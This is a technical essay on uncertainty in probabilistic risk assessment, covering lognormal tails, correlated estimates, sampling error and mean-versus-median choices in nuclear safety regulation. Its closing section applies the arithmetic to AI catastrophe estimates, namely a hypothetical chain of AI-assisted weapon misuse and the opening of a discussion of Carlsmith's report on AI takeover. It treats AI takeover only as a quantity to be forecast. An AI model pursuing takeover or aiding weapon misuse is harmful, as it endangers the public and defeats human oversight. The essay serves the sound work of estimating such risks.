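When n inputs have the same error factor, the error factor of their product is that value raised to the power √n. For example, three inputs with an error factor of 10 each have a sigma² of 1.96, so their product has a sigma² of 3 × 1.96 = 5.88 and an error factor of 54.

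Suppose an accident requires three independent safety barriers to fail, each with a median failure probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 10. The probability that all three fail has a median of 10⁻⁶, a mean of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. Values above the 95th percentile contribute 78% of the mean, compared with 40% for each barrier, so moderately uncertain inputs can produce a result whose mean depends mostly on the tail. The same arithmetic applies to any chain of conditional probabilities, including those in models of AI risk.

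Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 10⁻³, which is nearly 20 times the 95th percentile of the product. The chance that all three barriers' failure probabilities exceed their 95th percentiles is only 1 in 8,000.

When independent lognormal inputs are multiplied, the squares of the logarithms of their error factors add, so the input with the largest error factor contributes most to the uncertainty of the product. With error factors of 3, 10 and 30, the product has an error factor of 70. Removing all the uncertainty from the input with an error factor of 3 would lower this only to 61.

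Means also multiply when the inputs are independent, so the mean of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ is the cube of the mean for one barrier, 0.027. Many PRA programs therefore calculate a "point estimate" by putting the mean of every input into the cut sets. This gives the right mean for the top event only if the inputs within each cut set are independent.

### Inputs estimated from the same data

Two identical pumps can fail independently even when the analyst's uncertainties about their failure probabilities are correlated. If the analyst estimated one failure probability from the records of all such pumps and used it for both, any error in the estimate affects both. This is called the state-of-knowledge correlation, an idea that later work credits to a 1981 article by Apostolakis and Kaplan on pitfalls in risk calculations.

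Suppose two pumps of the same type share a failure probability that is either 0.001 or 0.019, with each value equally likely. Squaring the mean of 0.01 gives a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ that both pumps fail. But the true probability of a double failure is either 0.001² or 0.019², and these average 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For any distribution, the mean of the square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance.

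For a lognormal, the failure probability equals the median times exp(sigma × Z), where Z is a standard normal variable. If n components share the same failure probability, they share the same Z, and the probability that all n fail is

median^n × exp(n × sigma × Z)

This is a lognormal whose sigma is n times that of one component, so its mean is median^n × exp(n² × sigma² / 2). The product of the n separate means is only median^n × exp(n × sigma² / 2). Dividing the first by the second gives

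mean of the product / product of the means = exp(n(n − 1) × sigma² / 2)

| Components sharing one estimate | EF 3 | EF 10 | EF 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 72 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 357 | 370,000 |

For two pumps, each with a median failure probability of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the median probability that both fail is 10⁻⁶. If the analyst treats the two estimates as independent, the mean is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the error factor is 26. If the pumps share one estimate, the mean is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the error factor is 100.

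The larger figures in the table depend on extreme values. Half of the mean for two pumps comes from failure probabilities above 0.05, which the analyst considers 0.26% likely. For three pumps, half comes from failure probabilities above 0.36, which have a probability of about 1 in 75,000. Nearly a quarter of the three-pump mean comes from failure probabilities above 1, which are impossible. The correlation is real, but the formula's factor of 357 is reliable only if the lognormal curve is accurate more than four standard deviations above its median.

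The formula also assumes that the components have exactly the same failure probability. For two components whose log failure probabilities have a correlation of r, the ratio is exp(r × sigma²). At an error factor of 10, a correlation of one half reduces the ratio from 7.1 to 2.7. The assumption matters because published ranges, such as those of Rasmussen's team, often mix uncertainty with real differences between plants. If some of the spread reflects real differences between individual pumps, the analyst should sample that part separately for each pump.

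Smith and Koonce describe the same choice for the two diesel generators. An analyst who thinks the generators are nearly alike can pool their records and estimate one failure probability, which then appears squared in the cut set. If the analyst thinks they differ, each probability can be estimated from that generator's own record, which makes each estimate more uncertain but links the two less closely.

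In a simulation, the analyst accounts for the correlation by drawing one value per trial and using it for every component in the group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises analysts to group components by data source, so pumps of the same type belong in separate groups if their failure rates come from different data sets. It also warns that ignoring the correlation can remove cut sets from the model, because software usually discards those below a chosen frequency. Suppose an event that happens once in 1,000 years leads to an accident if three of the pumps described above fail. Multiplying the means gives 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, so a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ would remove this cut set, even though its mean is 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ when the pumps share an estimate.

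A common-cause failure is a physical event that disables several components, such as contaminated fuel that stops both generators. The state-of-knowledge correlation, by contrast, doesn't make components fail together, and it would disappear if the analyst learned the exact failure probability. A model needs to include both, and common causes often contribute more. If 5% of pump failures disabled both pumps, they would add about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of a double failure, more than twice the 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the shared estimate.

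### Leaks through valves in series

The standard nuclear example is an interfacing systems loss-of-coolant accident, in which water leaks from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into a connected low-pressure system. Two or more closed valves in series separate the systems. If all the valves fail, high-pressure water can burst the weaker pipes.

In *Interfacing System LOCAs at PWRs*, Bozoki, Kohut and Fitzpatrick explain that these loss-of-coolant accidents are rare but matter because they can open a direct path from the damaged core to the outside, bypassing the containment building. For three US plants, they estimated that the frequency of core damage from these accidents was between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The results depended most on how often a plant tested its valves for leaks.

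The valves in a line are often identical, so analysts estimate their failure rates from the same data, which makes the errors in those estimates correlated. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, Kim, Park and Jang (2014) calculated the effect of this correlation for South Korea's standard nuclear plants, whose safety assessments had ignored it. Each plant has four injection lines, with three check valves and a motor-operated valve in each, and two suction lines, with two motor-operated valves in each. An accident through a suction line also requires a relief valve to fail to open.

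| Path | Mean per year, correlation ignored | Mean per year, correlation included | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection lines | 1.15 × 10⁻¹² | 2.29 × 10⁻¹¹ | 20 |
| Suction lines | 1.77 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 286 |

The suction lines have the higher ratio, even though they have fewer identical valves in series, because the analysts assumed an error factor of 50 for the rupture of a motor-operated valve. At that error factor, sigma² is 5.66, and exp(5.66) is 286.

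The factor of 286 depends on implausibly high valve rupture rates. The assumed lognormal has a mean of 5.43 × 10⁻⁴ ruptures per valve per year and a median of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of the correlated result comes from rates above 2.6 ruptures per valve per year, which have a probability of about one in a million under that distribution. Ruling out rates above one rupture in 10 years would remove only 0.04% of the probability but lower the accident frequency from 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ per year. That is still about 24 times the uncorrelated figure, so the correlation remains important.

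The choice of data matters even more. Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with failure rates from four other sources. Without the correlation, the lowest result was 1.27 × 10⁻¹² per year, less than a thousandth of the original figure. That source used gamma distributions for failure rates, and including the correlation raised the result by a factor of only 4.3, to 5.5 × 10⁻¹² per year. The original result with correlation was more than 90,000 times higher.

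### Lognormal and gamma inputs

Part of the difference between the ratios of 286 and 4.3 comes from the shape of the curve. The gamma distribution for the valves had a shape parameter of 0.3 and an error factor of 18.8. A lognormal with the same error factor would give a ratio of 24.

Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, derived the corresponding formula for a gamma distribution with shape alpha:

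ratio = (1 + 1/alpha) × (1 + 2/alpha) × … × (1 + (n − 1)/alpha)

They compared the two curves after moment matching. Their formulas give these ratios:

| Components sharing one estimate | Lognormal, EF 5 | Gamma matched to EF 5 | Lognormal, EF 10 | Gamma matched to EF 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 357 | 94 |
| 4 | 312 | 64 | 127,000 | 1,800 |

With two components, the ratios are equal because the mean of a square depends only on the mean and variance, which the matched distributions share. With three or more, the mean of the product depends on the mean of higher powers of the failure rate, which is larger for the lognormal because its tail is heavier. Song and Kim prove that the lognormal's ratio is never smaller than the gamma's under this matching. *Comparison of state-of-knowledge correlation effect* (Song and Kim, 2024) extends the comparison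 to beta distributions.

The agreement for two components disappears if the analyst matches the curves differently. The cross-entropy method used at the Leibstadt plant gives a shape parameter of 0.51 for an error factor of 10. The ratio is then 3.0 for two components and 15 for three, compared with 7.1 and 357 for the original lognormal. Changing the prior to make updating easier can therefore lower the calculated risk for redundant components, even though each component's mean stays the same.

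### The effect on a whole plant

Valves in series are an extreme case, and the correlation usually has a small effect on a plant's total core damage frequency. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reported in 2008 that including the correlation raised this total by less than 10% in several plant models. In Choi's model, 3,641 of the 24,083 cut sets contain components with shared estimates, and including the correlation raises the total by 0.9%.

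If such cut sets contribute a fraction f of the uncorrelated total, the mean rises by f × (ratio − 1). With two components per cut set, a 10% rise requires a fraction of 18% at an error factor of 3, 1.6% at 10 and 0.14% at 30. EPRI gives similar approximate limits of 18%, 2% and "much less than 1%" for the same error factors. At high error factors, a cut set that looks negligible in the point estimate can therefore noticeably raise the total.

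EPRI adds that the correlation can matter to a particular decision even when it has little effect on the total. Plant owners often use a PRA to calculate how much a proposed modification would change the risk. If the modification mainly affects a few redundant components of the same type, the correlation can alter that result much more than it alters the plant total.

### Sampling error in a simulated mean

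A simulated mean varies from run to run because each run uses different random draws. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the standard deviation of the result divided by the square root of the number of draws, N. For a lognormal, the standard error as a fraction of the mean is

√((exp(sigma²) − 1) / N)

The analyst needs four times as many draws to halve the error. The table gives the standard error for 10,000 draws. The last column shows how rarely a draw falls among the high values that account for half of the mean square. The mean square largely determines the standard deviation of a wide lognormal.

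| Error factor | Standard error with 10,000 draws | Frequency of such draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75% | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1 in 390 |
| 30 | 8.4% | 1 in 56,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 in 93 million |

At an error factor of 100, most simulation runs miss the highest values, so the simulated mean is usually too low, even with 10,000 draws per run. A few runs include an enormous value, which makes their mean much too high.

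The software's estimate of the error does not reveal the problem, because it uses the standard deviation of the draws, which is also too low when the highest values are missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests increasing the number of draws until the standard error reaches a small chosen value or stops changing much. This works well at an error factor of 10, but at 100 the standard error can look small and stable because no run has yet included one of the values that would raise it.

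Shared estimates can create this problem even when no single input is very wide. If two pumps share an estimate with an error factor of 10, the probability that both fail has an error factor of 100, and the mean estimated from 10,000 draws has a standard error of 50%. For the two Korean valves, each with an error factor of 50, the chance that none of 10,000 draws reaches the rupture rates that account for half of the mean is 99%.

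The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer draws than ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. The software divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice. For a single lognormal and 10,000 draws, this reduces the standard error from 2.5% to about 0.5% at an error factor of 10. At an error factor of 100, the standard error falls only from 50% to 46%, because nearly all the variance lies within the highest slice, which gets only one draw.

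Simulation error can be visible even in ordinary models. Choi ran 100 simulations of the plant model, each with 100,000 draws. The simulated means ranged from 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per year, with a standard deviation of 1.2%. This random variation is larger than the 0.9% effect of the correlation, so a single run could not reliably show that effect. In Smith and Koonce's example with ten inputs, the simulated mean with a shared value was 0.11, while the exact mean is 0.095.

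Choi avoids this error by calculating the mean directly. The mean of each cut set has an exact formula when its inputs are lognormal, even if some inputs share an estimate, and the cut set means add up to the mean of the total. Choi uses simulation only for the error factor of the total, which ranged from 4.43 to 4.54 over the 100 runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5%.

The exact formula includes the valve rupture rates above 2.6 per year that a short simulation would probably miss. A short simulation in effect cuts off the tail at a point that depends on the number of draws. If an engineer considers such rates impossible, the analyst should set an explicit upper limit in the prior.

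## Choosing and testing the headline number

The choice between a mean and a median can reverse a ranking and decide whether a plant appears to meet a safety benchmark. Suppose accident sequence A has a median frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and an error factor of 30, while sequence B has a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 3. B's median is five times A's, but A has the higher mean, at 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year against 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Many nuclear regulators use 10⁻⁴ per year as a benchmark for core damage. The sum of the medians, 6 × 10⁻⁵, is below that benchmark, while the sum of the means, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, is above it.

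The mean is the better headline number for most decisions. But an assessor should test it before quoting it, because a lead like A's can depend on frequencies for which nobody has evidence.

### The case for the mean

For a known frequency lambda, the chance of an accident in a short time t is lambda × t. An assessor who has only a distribution for lambda should average lambda × t over that distribution, which gives the mean frequency times t. For the engineer's median of 0.001 per year and error factor of 10, the chance of an accident next year is therefore close to the mean of 0.27%, not the median of 0.1%.

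The difference affects how much it is worth paying for safety. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $27 million a year using the mean and $10 million using the median. A safety system that prevents the accident for $15 million a year is worth buying on the first figure but not on the second. An insurer covering a very large number of such plants, with independent uncertainties, would pay about $27 million per plant per year.

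This argument assumes that each accident causes the same loss whichever frequency is true. If the first accident would close the plant for good, the assessor should instead average the probability of at least one accident. The two figures can differ greatly when the distribution is wide. With the engineer's median and an error factor of 100, the expected number of accidents over a 40-year licence is 2, but the chance of at least one is only 19%. Half of the expected accidents come from frequencies above 2.5 per year, at which the plant would have more than 100 accidents in 40 years. With an error factor of 10, the expected number is 0.11 and the chance of at least one is 8.5%, so the choice matters much less.

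An assessor may also want to give extra weight to large disasters. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed this in 1980, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The committee's formula raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, so 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The exponent changes the measure of loss but not the averaging over uncertain frequencies. An assessor who is especially worried about high frequencies can likewise apply extra weight and state it openly.

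Means are also more practical because they add up across sequences and plants, which Lewis showed is not true of medians. A plant owner can therefore divide a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year among ten sequences and check each share separately.

### Three ways to apply a limit

A regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year can compare it with the median, the mean or a high percentile such as the 95th. Using the 95th percentile amounts to demanding 95% confidence that the true frequency is below the limit. The table shows the highest median frequency that would pass under each rule:

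| Error factor | Median rule | Mean rule | 95th percentile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The median rule sets the same limit for a well-studied plant and a poorly understood one, and greater uncertainty can even help a plant pass. If industry records fix the mean at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, an error factor of 3 gives a median of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which fails, while an error factor of 10 gives a median of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, which passes.

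The 95th percentile rule is the strictest of the three at these error factors, but it has the same weakness for very wide distributions, because with a fixed mean the 95th percentile falls as the error factor rises above about 15. High confidence is also hard to demonstrate for rare accidents. The advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that large-scale fuel melting was much rarer than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, because sabotage, earthquakes and other causes could make several systems fail together. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release if the fuel melted.

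Under the mean rule, widening a distribution never helps the plant pass, and the owner has an incentive to argue for a narrower one. An owner who persuades the regulator that an error factor is 10 rather than 30 can pass with a median three times as high, so the regulator has to examine the error factor as closely as the median.

### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC chose the mean in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), a paper by the agency's executive director for its commissioners, sets out the two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all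 other causes.

The commissioners gave two reasons for using means. Cost-benefit analysts customarily use them, and means are the correct figures for comparing risks of death. The second reason holds because a national death rate is itself a mean, the number of deaths divided by the population. Comparing a reactor's median risk with that rate would mix two kinds of average.

The commissioners wrote that, in addition to using a mean, assessors had to quantify the important uncertainties as far as was reasonable, and understand them. For severe accidents, many of these uncertainties came from a lack of experience and from poorly understood physics, such as how a melting core behaves and how much pressure the containment building can take. So the commissioners asked for sensitivity studies, in which the analyst changes an assumption and recalculates the result. They wanted these studies to show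 the range of results and the scientific or engineering assumptions responsible for most of the variation. An assumed upper tail is a good example of such an assumption, though the examples in the policy statement are physical ones.

The same policy statement proposed that the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material be below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year. At an error factor of 30, that would require a median below 1 in 8.5 million. The agency stopped work on defining a large release in 1993, after its staff found that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the health objectives.

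The benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage came later and has a lower status. The commissioners called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. Travers recommended keeping it as a subsidiary objective, partly because it could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants, and stressed that the safety goals are targets, not limits. A mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year is therefore a reason for the NRC to look harder at a plant, but it does not show that the plant is unsafe.

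### Current guidance and national limits

The main US guidance on using a PRA to justify changes at an existing plant is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. It tells plant owners to start by comparing mean values with the agency's acceptance guidelines. The means should come from carrying the input uncertainties through the whole model. An owner can skip that calculation only after showing that the state-of-knowledge correlation is unimportant.

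Travers notes that the guide covers uncertainty in the parameters, in the model, and in the model's completeness, meaning risks the analyst has left out. A wide lognormal involves the first two. Sampling from the curve accounts for uncertainty about the parameter, but choosing a lognormal over another curve is a modelling assumption.

When the NRC announced the current revision of the guide in January 2018, it said it had expanded the discussion of uncertainties, including what happens when an analyst adds up risks from different sources. The revision follows the agency's guidance on PRA uncertainties, NUREG-1855. NUREG-1855 identifies the effect of uncertainty on the comparison with the NRC's acceptance guidelines as particularly important. An error factor that doubles a mean matters far more when the result is just below the guideline than when it is a hundredth of the guideline.

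Some of the thresholds are very low. In *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making*, Cunningham describes a rule that lets plants that have adopted a risk-based approach to fire protection make a change without prior review if it raises the core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁷ per year and meets other conditions. An increase with a median of 4 × 10⁻⁸ and an error factor of 10 would meet this limit if judged by its median, but not if judged by its mean, which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Cunningham also quotes the NRC's 1995 policy that the PRAs behind its decisions should be as realistic as practicable, so an analyst who widens an error factor only to be cautious departs from that policy.

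Other countries use similar benchmarks but give them different force. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarise a survey of more than 20 national organisations. These are some of the criteria for core damage at existing plants:

| Country | Frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | Objective |
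| Japan | 10⁻⁴ | Objective |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ | Limit in law, and objective |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ | Limit |
| Mexico | 10⁻⁵ | Limit |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | Limit |

Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Several countries, including South Korea, Romania and Slovenia, expect new plants to meet a figure ten times lower than the one for existing plants.

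The survey's table of core damage criteria lists a frequency for each country but doesn't specify which statistic to compare with it. For sequences A and B together, the choice of statistic would determine whether the total meets a criterion of 10⁻⁴ per year. A total above that benchmark misses an objective in the United States but would exceed a limit in Hungary or Switzerland, where a dispute over the upper tail of one input could therefore have much more serious consequences for the owner.

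South Korea's rules for plant changes leave some room for this kind of doubt. According to Gordon and colleagues, the regulator rejects a change that would raise the core damage frequency by more than 10⁻⁵ per year. It allows one that adds less than 10⁻⁶ if the plant's existing frequency is below 10⁻⁴, and examines cases in between in detail. Having this middle range suits wide distributions better than a single cutoff, because a change by a factor of two or three in the mean is less likely to turn an approval into a refusal.

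### The case against the mean

Two thirds of sequence A's mean comes from frequencies above its 95th percentile, 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Frequencies above 10⁻³ per year have a probability of only 1.3% but supply 44% of the mean. Changing the tail above the 95th percentile can halve or double the mean but leaves the median at 10⁻⁵ and the 75th percentile at 4 × 10⁻⁵. Critics of the mean conclude that a headline number should rest on the part of the distribution that someone has judged.

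A defender of the mean can answer that the distribution is wrong. If the assessor believes the frequency cannot exceed 10⁻³ per year, the prior should exclude higher values, and the mean of the corrected prior is the right figure. This is correct in principle, and it works when there is a known reason for a limit. It works less well when the expert has no opinion about the top 5%, because several tails are then equally reasonable and each has its own mean. In that case, the assessor should report a range of means.

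The defender can also point out that a number may be stable because it leaves out something important. Suppose inspectors believe there is a 4% chance that a plant has a hidden design flaw. The frequency of a serious accident is 0.01 per year with the flaw and 10⁻⁵ per year without it. The median and the 95th percentile are both 10⁻⁵ per year, because the flaw is less than 5% likely. The mean is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, about 40 times as high. Neither percentile would change even if the flaw made an accident certain within a year. Similarly, the median homeowner loses nothing to fire in a given year but still has reason to buy insurance.

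Critics can fairly reply that the inspectors have named a flaw and given it a probability, which other people can dispute, whereas nobody has named anything that would make sequence A happen once in 500 years. That possibility comes from the analyst's choice of a lognormal curve. This is a strong objection to trusting A's mean, but it doesn't justify using the median, which is as insensitive to a real flaw as to an invented one.

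Another objection to the mean is that it misleads readers about what is likely. There is an 85% chance that A's true frequency is below its mean, and only a 23% chance that A is more frequent than B. Readers who take the mean for a typical value will misjudge both probabilities. The remedy is to print the median beside the mean. For a lognormal, the geometric mean equals the median, so using it would not settle the choice between mean and median. The dispute over geometric means in estimates of AI risk is partly about that same choice.

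*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide published by the NRC, lists among its frequently asked questions whether the mean core damage frequency is meaningful when it is highly uncertain. The guide also states that the agency never bases a decision on PRA results alone. A mean that depends on the upper tail is therefore less dangerous in nuclear regulation than in a field where the headline number is most of the evidence.

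The mean is the right quantity for a decision about expected losses, but the critics show that an analyst may not know it well. An assessor can accept both points by reporting the mean and showing how much it changes under different choices for the unsupported assumptions.

### Testing the mean in six steps

To use the two sequences as a worked example, suppose A starts with a pressure surge that has a median frequency of 0.1 per year and an error factor of 3. Core damage follows only if two valves of the same type both fail. Each valve has a median failure probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 9.74. If the inputs are independent, A has the median of 10⁻⁵ per year and the error factor of 30 given above.

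**1. Report four figures.** The assessor gives the median, mean, 95th percentile and tail share for each sequence and for the total. The figures for the total assume that A and B are independent and come from numerical integration:

| | Sequence A | Sequence B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, per year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean, per year | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
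| 95th percentile, per year | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tail share | 66% | 16% | 41% |

The mean of the total is above the benchmark, but the true total has only a 36% chance of exceeding it. The top 5% of A's values alone supply 38% of the total mean. The total's tail share of 41% looks moderate and doesn't show this, so each sequence needs its own figures.

**2. Changing the tail but keeping the percentiles** Setting every value of A above its 95th percentile equal to that percentile lowers A's mean to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and B ranks first again. The assessor should then try a heavier tail. A Pareto tail with an index of 1.1, for example, raises A's mean to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

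It also helps to work out where the ranking changes. A leads if its top 5% of values average more than 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or 2.3 times the 95th percentile. Under the lognormal, that average is 1.1 × 10⁻³ per year. An engineer can discuss whether such a frequency is believable, but most can't do the same for a value of sigma.

**3. Varying the error factor.** Halving and doubling the error factor is a reasonable test for a judged range, since few experts can tell an error factor of 30 from one of 20. The assessor has to hold the median fixed, because holding the mean fixed would also fix the headline number. A overtakes B when A's error factor is 23, and the total mean reaches 10⁻⁴ when A's error factor is about 14.5.

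**4. Physical limits and past records**

Limits are easiest to defend for individual inputs, where engineers know the equipment. Suppose the operators are sure they would have noticed a valve that failed more than one time in ten. Moving every higher value down to 0.1 changes less than 5% of each valve's distribution, but it lowers A's mean to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, below B's.

An accident-free operating record acts as a softer limit. If neither sequence has occurred in 1,000 reactor-years, A's mean falls by half, to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, while B's falls only from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. To avoid counting the record twice, the assessor should first check that the prior does not already include it.

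**5. Adding the state-of-knowledge correlation.** The two valves are of the same type, so the analyst probably estimated their failure probabilities from the same data. Using one value for both multiplies A's mean by 6.8, to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and raises its error factor to 108. The median does not change. This is the largest effect in the test, and an assessor who looked only at A's final distribution would miss it.

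The earlier tests apply to the new figure as well. Half of it comes from the 0.3% chance that the valve failure probability is above 0.46. With the operators' limit of 0.1, A's mean under the shared estimate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, still more than twice B's.

**6. Tracing the result to its inputs.** The two valves account for 90% of the uncertainty in sequence A and the surge for 10%, measured by the squared logarithms of the error factors. Better data on surges would therefore hardly change the result. The assessor should look for data on the valves, and find out who supplied their error factor and on what grounds.

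The table collects the results. B's mean is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year in every row except the one with the operating record:

| Assumption | Mean of A, per year | Mean of total, per year | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
| A's top 5% set to its 95th percentile | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | B |
| Pareto tail for A, index 1.5 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
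| Pareto tail for A, index 1.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
| Error factor of 15 for A | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | B |
| Error factor of 60 for A | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
| Valve failure probability at most 0.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | B |
| 1,000 reactor-years without A or B | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ | B |
| Valves share one estimate | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | A |
| Shared estimate, at most 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | A |

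### What a reviewer should conclude

A reviewer should not accept the ranking of A above B based on the original means, because it reverses under four of the nine changes, each of which a competent analyst might have made from the start. The reviewer should not accept the ranking by medians either, because the shared valve estimate puts A well ahead even with a strict limit on the valves.

The comparison with the benchmark is more robust. The total mean stays above 10⁻⁴ per year in every row, though by 6% or less in three of them. Even setting the top 5% of both sequences to their 95th percentiles leaves it at 1.03 × 10⁻⁴. However, all the rows keep the lognormal shape below the 95th percentile. If an expert gave only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each sequence, those values imply only that the total mean is at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the benchmark. The reviewer can say that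 the mean is probably at or above 10⁻⁴, that the true frequency is more likely to be below 10⁻⁴ than above it, and that a claim to meet the benchmark would need better evidence.

That evidence may be easy to get. If 100 tests of these valves produced no failures, A's mean with the shared estimate would fall from 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. B would then clearly rank first, and the total would be about 7 × 10⁻⁵, below the benchmark. Under the prior, the probability of no failures in 100 tests is 39%. If one or more valves failed, A's mean would rise to about 9 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and the owner would have test data to justify replacing them.

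If no tests are possible and the owner can afford to fix only one sequence, with both fixes costing the same, A is the better choice. If A's tail stops at the 95th percentile, fixing A instead of B would forgo a reduction of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Fixing B instead of A would forgo 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year if the original lognormal is right, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with the heavier Pareto tail, and 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ if the valves share an estimate with no limit. The reviewer cannot tell which of these assumptions is true, but the possible loss from neglecting A is much larger than from neglecting B.

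## How the upper tail affects AI catastrophe estimates

A few high values can set the mean of an AI catastrophe estimate, just as they can for a reactor accident. In a lognormal model, those values come from the assumed curve. Three prominent kinds of AI estimate do not use lognormals: a 2022 analysis of AI takeover, a set of cyberattack models from December 2025, and the main forecasting surveys. Their high values come mostly from particular people's answers, so the lognormal formula for the tail's share of the mean does not apply. To judge the tail's effect on these estimates, a reader needs to know who gave the highest answers and how the analyst combined them with the rest.

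### An invented misuse chain

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often someone will cause a catastrophe with a weapon that AI helped them to build. Someone has to make an attempt, the AI's help has to prove decisive, and the defences have to fail. An expert gives these values, which the analyst treats as lognormal:

| Step | Median | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 10 |
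| Probability that AI help proves decisive | 0.01 | 10 |
| Probability that defences fail | 0.1 | 3 |

The medians multiply to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The mean is much higher, and it depends on whether the expert's errors about the first two steps are linked. They probably are, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become is likely to underestimate both how many people try to misuse it and how often it helps them. If the estimates for both steps depend entirely on one judgment about AI, the mean rises by a factor of 7.1, as it does for two pumps that share one estimate with an error factor of 10.

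| | Independent steps | One judgment behind the first two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Median, per year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean, per year | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 95th percentile, per year | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Error factor | 31 | 114 |
| Tail share | 67% | 89% |
| Mean after 3 years without a catastrophe | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |

The means correspond to one catastrophe in about 1,100 years and one in about 160 years. Half of the higher mean comes from cases with at least five attempts a year in which AI help is decisive at least half the time. Under the expert's figures, those cases have a probability of only 0.26%. Nearly a third of the higher mean comes from values above 1 for the second step, which is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. Capping these values at 1 lowers the higher mean to 5.3 × 10⁻³ per year.

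A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about such estimates. The probability of three years without one is 99.7% under the first distribution and 99.0% under the second, so we cannot tell from that record which is closer to the truth. The record does rule out the most extreme frequencies, which lowers the higher mean by more than half, but the updated mean is still 26 times the median. Nuclear analysts can collect 100 reactor-years of experience in one year from 100 reactors. AI analysts have only one world to observe, and years with weaker AI are little guide to years with stronger AI.

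### Carlsmith's six steps and a contest essay

The best-known chain of this kind for AI takeover comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

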